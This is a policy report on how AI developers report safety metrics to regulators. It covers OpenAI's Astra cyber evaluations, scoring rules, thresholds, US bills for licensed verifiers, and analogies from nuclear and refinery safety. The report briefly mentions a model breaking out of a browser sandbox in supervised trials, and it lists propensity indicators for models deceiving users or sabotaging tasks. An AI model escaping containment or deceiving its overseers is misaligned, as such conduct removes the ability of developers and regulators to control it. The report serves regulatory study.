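# Reporting AI Safety Metrics to Regulators, and How Regulators Use Them

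## What safety metrics are and why regulators ask for them

A safety metric is a defined quantity, measured in a stated way, that gives evidence of how safe a system or its developer's practices are. Regulators of nuclear plants, cars and hospitals have used such metrics for decades. In the last few years, governments have begun to ask AI developers for them too, especially developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The requests cover scores on dangerous-capability tests, risk estimates, incident reports and, for driverless cars, crash counts.

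On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also told the US administration that it would delay the release. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs before anyone uses it. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny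 as AI advances* (2026) that US officials had reviewed the model before release, and called the process voluntary and "productive". Astra came out on 3 September.

An official would learn little from the 100% score alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, warns that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data probably included some of these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in by using a different published one it recalled. ExploitBench also tests known flaws, whereas the Critical level concerns finding unknown ones in well-defended systems, so OpenAI needed slower trials under expert supervision. In one of them, Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but the build turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to break out of the official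 release. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran its own tests and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings don't contradict each other, since the targets differed, but they suggest different levels of risk, and someone has to weigh them.

US officials were less accommodating in June 2026, when OpenAI presented the capabilities of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and they asked the company to hold back. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI then gave access only to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI released the model widely in July, after negotiations described in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell which test results, if any, influenced the officials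 in either case.

### The terms

ExploitBench makes a decent specimen of a metric because its counting rule is explicit. The graders look for 16 signs of progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code up to running arbitrary commands, and the model gets five attempts. Write *s* for the credit on one flaw and *f* for the number of different signs the model showed across those attempts:

*s* = 1 if any attempt runs arbitrary commands; otherwise *s* = *f*/16

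The score is the average of *s* over all 41 flaws. A model that succeeded fully on 40 of them and showed 8 signs on the last would get 40.5/41, or 98.8%. The scoring rule is part of the metric. OpenAI changed it slightly between GPT-5.6 and Astra and says the change raised scores a little, so comparing the two models requires scores computed under the same version of the rule.

An indicator is a metric that people track in place of something they cannot measure directly. For example, nobody can test how many novices would manage to build a biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI instead gives its models 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, on the theory that hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main things a novice lacks. Nearly every score for dangerous capability is an indicator, and how good it is depends on whether the theory behind it is right.

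A threshold is a value of an indicator at which a stated response is considered or required. OpenAI's threshold on the virology questions is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored in a trial with 36 virologists, whose average was 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI calls such thresholds "indicative", meaning that passing one contributes to a judgement about the model's risk tier. A risk tier is a level that the developer defines in advance and links to particular safeguards. Based on this and other tests, OpenAI put Astra in the High tier for biology. The definition of the Critical tier for cybersecurity contains no number. It refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company judges what counts as many or as hardened.

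Leading indicators change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators count harm that has occurred. Astra's exploit scores before its release are a leading indicator, and a yearly count of deaths and injuries from AI incidents would be a lagging one. Lagging indicators are hard to improve on for common harms. For a rare catastrophe, they stay at zero until it is too late to prevent the harm, which is why so much of what governments ask of frontier developers concerns capability. However, a leading indicator may turn out not to predict harm.

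Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts events, the denominator of a rate. Ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a much worse record than ten in a billion. In a test, exposure is the number of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute had two versions of Astra attack a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer version succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older in all 11 that ran to completion. That is impressive, but 12 runs is a small number. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty.

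### The information gap and the evidence dilemma

Almost everything in the Astra case came from OpenAI or from people to whom OpenAI gave access, which is normal. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, lists what developers hold and outsiders lack: the model, the training data, the internal documents that explain design decisions, the logs of how people use the system, and the computing power and software tools to analyse any of it. Access to one of these does not make up for lacking the others. An official with access to a model but no logs, for example, can find out what it is able to do but not what it does in everyday use.

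*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for having developers routinely report safety information. It describes an "information deficit" between industry and government. Policymakers who cannot see how a technology is designed and used cannot choose sensible objectives for regulating it, let alone build the institutions to do so. The paper cites the first drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not cover the large general-purpose models that soon mattered most. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. AI had public incident databases, but these recorded harms from systems already in use and left out near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The paper argues that reporting would make people aware of risks, push careless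 developers to adopt the practices of careful ones, and give governments enough information to act.

The authors are frank about what could go wrong. Developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose. They may fear lawsuits, or rivals who stay silent. The objection that seems hardest to shake off is that a duty to disclose test results gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly, since it cannot be made to report what it never found out. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for companies that report, with penalties and approved auditors to deter false reports. A safe harbour deals with the fear of liability, though it does little about embarrassment. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and other authors were on its staff, so this is partly a case from inside the industry.)

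Governments face a second difficulty, distinct from the information gap. Companies already hold some of the evidence governments want, but some of it does not exist yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this policymakers' "evidence dilemma". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment published in November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society open to serious harm.

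The Carnegie paper presents California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, as a way to ease the dilemma. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that later rules can be better informed. The slogan for this approach, "trust but verify," comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law. The approach is a sensible bet, but reporting closes the information gap more directly than it eases the dilemma. Companies can share test results as soon as they have them, but collecting more scores will not by itself show whether high scores on virology questions lead to attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautioned that the usefulness of the new reporting rules was still uncertain because they were so recent.

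### Who receives the figures

Five public bodies matter most here, and they are quite unlike one another.

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send it a safety report on each covered model and, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, reports of serious incidents.
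- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments under SB 53.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the federal standards agency NIST, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* puts its total at more than 40 assessments, some of them on versions with the guardrails turned down.
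- The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that runs its own tests of frontier models and publishes many of the results. It has no power to stop a release.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, collects crash reports from companies that make or run driverless cars, and can order recalls.

Kolt and colleagues proposed four things that a recipient of safety reports needs: secure handling of sensitive information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They called this combination a new "muscle" for governments. The two testing institutes have the technical competence but much less authority over developers. California's office has statutory authority, but before SB 53 it had little reason to employ people who can understand a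 capability evaluation. It has begun to hire them, and someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works there.

### From choice to decision

A safety metric passes through six steps between a developer's laboratory and a regulator's decision. The steps depend on one another, so a good test is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result.

1. Choose what to measure. Without this step companies report whatever they already have. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, demanded "information, reports, or records" on the training of powerful models and, as Kolt and colleagues observed, did not specify what those had to contain.

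2. Measure it in a stated way. Otherwise two honest people can get opposite answers from one test. On a set of 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, where the threshold is 80%, OpenAI reports 63.33% for Astra if a refusal to answer counts as a failure and 90% if it counts as a success.

3. Set thresholds. If nobody does, every result is open to argument after the fact, when a release date is near and the pressure is greatest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the unpublished US review framework, found no clear definition of the "state-of-the-art" capabilities or the national security risks that bring a model under it.

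4. Report the result to someone who can act on it. Where this link is missing the authority may not know that there is anything to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes this point about models that companies use only in-house: regulators have no independent way to learn which ones exist or what they can do.

5. Check the report. Without checks a regulator has only the company's word, and even careful companies slip. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication because it had configured the tests wrongly. How well SB 53 provides for checking is in dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions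 of the state's attorney general. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues take a kinder view, since they describe the approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but they too want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

6. Decide. If no decision can follow, the other five steps produce paperwork. The decision need not be about the developer. After the UK institute's tests of Astra, the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Its deputy technology chief added that the results were no proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation: the model had its safeguards off, and the network was a simulation.

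## When a regulator can regulate by results

How much weight a safety metric carries depends on the kind of rule it serves. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in: when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its work affects other people. Suppose a government wants to stop criminals from using a company's AI model to break into computers. It could write any of these rules:

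- The developer must run an approved filter on every request and close any account that the filter flags three times.
- The developer must keep the number of successful break-ins carried out with the model below five a year, by whatever means it likes.
- The developer must work out how criminals could use the model, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records for inspectors.

The filter rule prescribes the means. The break-in rule requires a result and lets the firm choose the means, which makes it results-based regulation (most of the literature says "performance-based"). The planning rule is management-based regulation, in which the firm has to manage its own risks and the government checks that it does. Under the break-in rule, a metric alone determines compliance. Under the planning rule, the firm may choose its own metrics, and under the filter rule, an inspector mostly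 needs to know whether the filter is on.

A results-based rule can target something other than the final harm. Break-ins are hard to count, so the government might instead require the model to refuse 99.9% of a set of test requests. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of regulators and academics, describes the same choice for aircraft. A rule could demand that nobody be hurt in crashes, or only that planes have enough engine power to climb quickly. The narrower target gives the firm less freedom, and it protects people only if meeting it reduces the harm. Precise wording also makes a rule easier to check. A railway might have to stop trackside plants from becoming "a fire hazard", which people can argue about, or keep them at least three feet from the track, which anyone can check with a tape measure.

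Management-based rules vary just as much. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such accidents. Since 1992, they have required firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit compliance every three years. A Massachusetts law is much weaker, since it requires firms to plan how to use less of their toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer even count a rule that only requires firms to disclose information as an elementary management-based rule, if the aim is to make managers pay attention.

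### The conditions

Coglianese and Lazer think the choice depends mainly on how much it costs the government to measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, and on whether firms resemble one another and use technology that stays the same for long. If they do, officials can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everybody.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes fast |
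|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Prescribe means or require results | Require results |
| **Results too costly to measure** | Prescribe means | Require risk management |

When officials can neither measure the result nor prescribe a method, firms know far more than the government about how to reduce the harm, and a management rule is meant to use that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out expensive plans in ways that help the public unless the regulator can make them take the public's interests seriously when they plan.

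Regulators can combine the approaches. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how American meat plants have to find the points where contamination could enter, set their own limits there and monitor them. Government inspectors also test for *Salmonella* against an enforceable standard. They checked that plants were testing for *E. coli* but could not enforce the results, mainly because the science was not good enough to support a standard. One beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, and inspectors failed to act. Its owner, ConAgra, then recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

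The claimed benefits of regulating by results have little evidence behind them. Supporters argue that firms can look for the cheapest way to comply and have a reason to invent better ways, and that the rule doesn't go out of date whenever the technology changes. Coglianese (2017) finds in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the reasons for preferring this approach "remain largely theoretical and conjectural". Little had changed since the 2002 workshop, where several people thought results-based rules were probably better than design rules in the vast majority of situations but admitted that there was little evidence for this. May assessed the claimed benefits and thought only greater flexibility and possibly lower costs for firms were fairly predictable. The cost to the government could rise or fall, and none of the studies that May reviewed covered the cost to the public. Researchers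 have rarely compared results-based and prescriptive rules, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that prescriptive rules work better.

Coglianese says that regulating by results fails when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, gives two examples of poorly defined performance. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Companies complied, but many adults also struggled to open the containers and, once they had, left them open. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but put children and smaller adults at additional risk. In both cases, firms met a standard that left out something people cared about. Similarly, an AI model could do very well on a test of refusals by refusing every question about chemistry, including harmless ones.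 The best-known failure of monitoring is Volkswagen's evasion of American emissions limits for seven years.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand applied results-based regulation to its whole building industry and ended up with tens of thousands of leaking homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people regard the episode as a canonical example of how not to regulate by results. The Building Act 1991 replaced a prescriptive system with a code, in force from January 1993, that set out what a building had to achieve. Builders could still use approved methods, or they could propose an "alternative solution" and use tests, comparisons or expert advice to show that it met the code. The government wanted cheaper and more inventive building. It did not rush the change, since *Regulating the Building Industry* (Layton) dates the industry's complaints about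 heavy-handed rules to the late 1970s, more than a decade before the Act.

The Act also let owners use a private certifier instead of the local council to check their buildings, and councils had to accept the private certificates. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction. A new national body, the Building Industry Authority, was responsible for approving the certifiers and working out how to verify that a building met the code.

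From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. They had no eaves, and their walls had a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene over a timber frame, often with no drainage gap behind it. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks and joints. Water got into the walls, could not get out, and rotted the frames.

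May draws on two official inquiries, which found weaknesses at nearly every stage where someone might have caught the problem. The code had no objective for providing shelter and gave little detail on what walls had to do about outside moisture. There were no approved methods for making buildings weathertight. Neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new cladding would perform, and the certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could build where the council was lenient and then choose between the council and a private certifier, which led to what May calls a "race to the bottom" in approval standards.

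PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected. Its central forecast was 42,000 dwellings and NZ$11.3 billion in repair and related costs, or about NZ$269,000 per home. The total was 6% of the country's annual output, according to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, which also gives estimates as high as NZ$33 billion. Several large building firms went into receivership. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance. Councils were often the only party left for owners to sue. The national government eventually offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs if the council paid another quarter, although no court had found the Building Industry Authority liable.

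May doesn't think regulation by results was the origin of the problem. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver suspended its use until Canada had updated its code, and lawsuits and new building rules followed in the United States. In New Zealand the problem went uncorrected until it became a crisis. Both inquiries supported keeping the approach, and the regime that replaced the old one in 2004 was, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, "still performance-based but more conservative". Some years later, when Layton wrote, no private organisation was registered to approve buildings. Layton also points out that NZ$11.3 billion is not the net cost of the reform. The figure is NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and a full calculation would subtract the benefits and leave out any damage that the old rules would also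 have allowed. Layton doesn't entirely rule out that the reform did more good than harm.

May's verdict seems right, but a leak can take years to show, which matters for AI. Nobody approving a house could observe the result the code required, so they had to predict it from the design of an unfamiliar wall. The code specified results, but in practice it depended on predictions by people who weren't equipped to make them.

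### Crashes and catastrophes

Driverless cars are close to the ideal case for a results-based rule because crashes are fairly frequent and it is usually clear whose car was involved. Suppose a rule allows two crashes per million miles. Over 50 million miles, a fleet that just met the standard would have about 100 crashes, give or take 10 or so by luck, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about 200. A regulator could tell the two fleets apart without knowing anything about the software.

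Now suppose that each of five developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with a frontier model. The chance that all five get through ten years without one is:

0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 95%

If the yearly risk is ten times higher, at 1 in 100, the chance of a clean record is:

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 61%

A decade without a catastrophe is therefore the likelier outcome in both cases, and the regulator would learn very little from it about which case was true. The 2002 workshop report likewise concluded that regulators cannot measure performance directly for rare catastrophes, such as nuclear accidents and oil spills, and have to predict it.

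Even more common harms can be hard to attribute to a particular model. A criminal may use three models in one attack, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A rule that capped AI-assisted break-ins at five a year would therefore be almost impossible to enforce. It would be easier to enforce a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Coglianese and Lazer allow regulators to measure something other than the harm itself if it correlates well with the harm, but for catastrophic misuse of AI, there have not yet been the events needed to check that correlation.

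Prescribing the methods developers must use looks no better, because frontier developers work in different ways and change their methods within months. The remaining option is to require developers to manage risk, and legislators have mostly chosen it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) surveyed AI rules around the world and found management-based regulation "almost across the board". California's later SB 53 also takes this approach, letting companies design their own risk management.

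Legislatures may also choose management rules because these rules let them avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark made this complaint about the proposed version of the EU's AI Act, which required documentation, monitoring and quality management but did not set acceptable levels of risk. Lawmakers left the details to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist largely of employees of the companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark think this is a poor way to decide what counts as discrimination, though it may be fine for standardizing screw threads.

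### Regulatory markets

Hadfield (then affiliated with OpenAI) and Clark (then at Anthropic) propose splitting regulation between the government and private companies. The government sets the required outcomes, which could be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in driverless cars. Private companies apply for licences to act as regulators, and the government judges their methods by whether they achieve those outcomes. Every AI company in the regulated sector must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes detailed requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations. The government also polices the private regulators and keeps them competing.

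Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would lead private regulators to invest in better tools. A private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples transactions and audits the bank's AI, which they think a government agency is unlikely to develop. A private regulator could also work in many countries at once, with a licence from each. Elected governments would decide how much harm is acceptable, a choice that management rules leave open. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not suit every problem.

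The conditions for regulating by results also apply when a government licenses private regulators to oversee companies. If officials can count fraudulent transactions, they can see which private regulators keep fraud low and withdraw licences from the others. If they cannot observe the outcome, they have to predict whether a regulator's methods will work, as New Zealand's certifiers had to predict whether a wall would leak.

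### The American bills of 2026

A version of the idea reached Congress this year as independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess how well AI developers control risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor, because it would have to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

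The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets an outcome as its safety standard. It requires enough risk mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Applicants for a verifier's licence propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce decides whether these are adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has assessed fall short of the standard, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

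A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The bill would also prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk. It has not become law, and in September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December.

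The states have been more cautious. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Developers don't have to use a verifier, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers. The law differs substantially from what Hadfield and Clark proposed because it sets no outcome for AI companies to achieve.

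Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model and campaigns for it. Virginia has only ordered a study. In *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asks a state commission to consider, among other things, whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk". It makes sense to answer that question before licensing anyone to use such metrics.

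### Objections and replies

A director of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that aggressive auditing and data-sharing could endanger companies' trade secrets and private records (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring a secure channel for verifiers' reports and allowing redactions in published ones. Verifiers would still see the unredacted material, which they need to form a reliable opinion.

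Others ask why the government shouldn't do the testing itself, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, replies that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) adds that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". This is a decent argument for having several groups compete to invent tests. But private verifiers don't have the missing tests either, and the Under Secretary would have to rule on each verifier's methods before anyone had settled which methods are good.

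The bill's standard is also vague, and people could disagree enormously about whether a frontier model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defends the bill's choice to license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, arguing that capabilities and best practices change. Detailed standards probably would age badly, but New Zealand's vague code needed competent people to interpret it and did not get them. The Under Secretary would have only 180 days after the bill's enactment to write minimum requirements for assessments.

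The most serious objection seems to be that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier might attract more customers, as lenient certifiers did in New Zealand. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, and congressional auditors would report on their independence every year. Fathom (2026) puts more weight on the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". That power could strongly deter lax verification for common harms, but a verifier that was lax about catastrophic risks could easily go ten years without a visible failure. The government could revoke a licence without waiting for a disaster, but only if its own staff could show that a verified model fell short, and they would need much of the expertise that private verifiers are meant to supply.

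Even a good verifier might not get a model restricted in time. Under the bill, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for catastrophic risk only once that risk was imminent. Fathom welcomes the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before then.

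## Choosing which indicators to report

Nuclear regulators had to choose safety indicators long before anyone asked AI developers for them. In the late 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task group to pick figures for power plants to report. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the group looked for indicators that met six criteria:

1. People can measure it objectively.
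2. It can carry a threshold based on risk, to guide what the plant and the regulator do.
3. It gives a reasonable sample of performance in the area it covers.
4. It is a valid sign of that performance, and others can verify it.
5. It encourages the plant and the regulator to take the right actions.
6. It leaves enough time to correct a problem before the public faces undue risk.

One indicator they chose is the number of unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation (about 80% of a year). Scrams are easy to count, and engineers could estimate how the risk of reactor core damage changes as the count rises.

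The group didn't apply the criteria rigidly. It kept unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems as indicators, although it could not tie either directly to data on risk. Requiring a full risk-based scale for every indicator would have excluded both. When the NRC compared its indicators with its own earlier ratings of 17 reactors, these two seemed to match the ratings most closely.

The indicators could generally tell superior reactors from poor ones, but they were less good at identifying average ones. Some reactors had poor ratings because of design problems and other issues for which nobody had a valid indicator. The NRC also compared figures on radioactive releases from 17 sites, 11 of them weak performers and six good ones. Four of the weak sites and none of the good ones crossed the first threshold, so seven of the 13 sites that didn't cross it were weak performers. This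 is one reason the NRC combines indicators with inspections and never meant the indicators to cover everything. It also expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid came out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents.

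BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by its worker injury rate. Most injuries come from ordinary accidents such as slips and falls, while explosions happen when dangerous materials escape from pipes and tanks. Preventing such escapes is called process safety, and it can get worse even as the injury rate improves. In July 2004, the refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. Yet between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year.

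BP also tracked the share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time. It fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below the 90% target. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline followed the measure's removal from the bonus formula in 2003. On 15 March 2005, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

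BP then appointed an outside panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its five American refineries, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The panel also thought staff were probably under-reporting near misses. BP combined the data that refineries did report as it moved up the company, so nobody could tell how an individual refinery was doing from the figures that formally reached the head of refining and marketing.

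The government made a similar mistake. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), a trade magazine's account of the Board's findings, reports that the federal workplace safety agency had focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery with few injuries and many leaks would not have stood out.

An injury rate meets some of the NRC's criteria. It is fairly objective, and a large site has enough injuries to show a trend. But it is not a valid measure of explosion risk, because slips and explosions have different causes. It also encouraged the wrong actions at the refinery. Consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 reported that managers paid more attention to individual injuries because these counted against them immediately, while the results of neglecting equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

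On 20 April 2010, the day the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, company executives were visiting the drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that led to lost work time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* found that offshore companies had also focused on personal safety and on lagging indicators of infrequent events.

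### The pyramid of process safety indicators

After Texas City, the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for better indicators. The union left in 2009, complaining that the committee was unbalanced. The API published the standard, RP 754, in April 2010. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes its four tiers:

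- Tier 1 counts the most serious unplanned releases from a process, such as those that hurt people, damage property or exceed a set quantity of a material.
- Tier 2 counts similar releases with smaller consequences.
- Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a tower exceeding its safe operating limit without a serious release.
- Tier 4 measures how well a company runs its precautions, for example how many inspections of critical equipment it completes on schedule.

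People usually draw the tiers as a pyramid, with the rare disasters at the top. According to *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, smaller events happen before larger ones, so an increase near the bottom may be a warning. This works only if the small events share some causes with the large ones, as leaks do with explosions but twisted ankles mostly don't.

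RP 754 turns the number of Tier 1 or Tier 2 events into a rate:

rate = events × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours equal a year's work by 100 people. A refinery with 2,000 workers would work about 4 million hours a year, so one event would give a rate of 0.05 and a second would double it to 0.10. Gomez (2012) reported in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* that a refinery of this size would probably have only one or two Tier 1 events a year, and that about 80% of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites, the figures could reliably show a change only if the yearly rate at least doubled.

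Events in the lower tiers are more common, but each site or company defines its own indicators for them, so outsiders cannot use them to compare refineries. Companies' annual public reports need to cover only Tiers 1 and 2, although employees also receive figures for Tiers 3 and 4. The Board complained about this in 2012, but the current edition of the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, from 2021, still describes the lower tiers as intended for internal use. The public therefore gets comparable figures about events that are too rare to reveal much about one site, and doesn't see the figures that could give that site early warning.

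The API's testimony quotes Andrew Hopkins, a researcher on industrial accidents, who thinks that whether an indicator is leading or lagging is "ultimately of little consequence". He thinks an indicator should measure whether the controls that people rely on are working. That seems a better starting point for AI than looking for any leading indicator, because even an injury rate can be a leading indicator of something.

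### Five families of AI indicators

Most of the safety indicators that an AI developer could report belong to one of five families:

- Capability: what a model can do, such as answering questions about virology experiments.
- Propensity: how often a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging a task.
- Safeguards: how well protections work, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) that fail.
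- Incidents: what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, in real use.
- Oversight: how well the developer's staff understand, check and control what its AI systems do.

None of the families fully meets the NRC's six criteria.

| Family | Objective | Risk-based threshold | Reasonable sample | Valid and verifiable | Encourages right actions | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Yes, with a fixed set-up | Partly | Good for coding, patchy elsewhere | Partly | Partly | Usually |
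| **Propensity** | Mostly | Not yet | Poor | Weak | Partly | Usually |
| **Safeguards** | Yes, for known attacks | Partly | Known attacks only | Partly | Yes | Usually |
| **Incidents** | Only with shared definitions | For common harms | Detected cases only | Valid, but hard to verify | May discourage reporting | Near misses only |
| **Oversight** | Varies | Not yet | Fair | Hard to verify | Yes, if it reflects practice | Sometimes |

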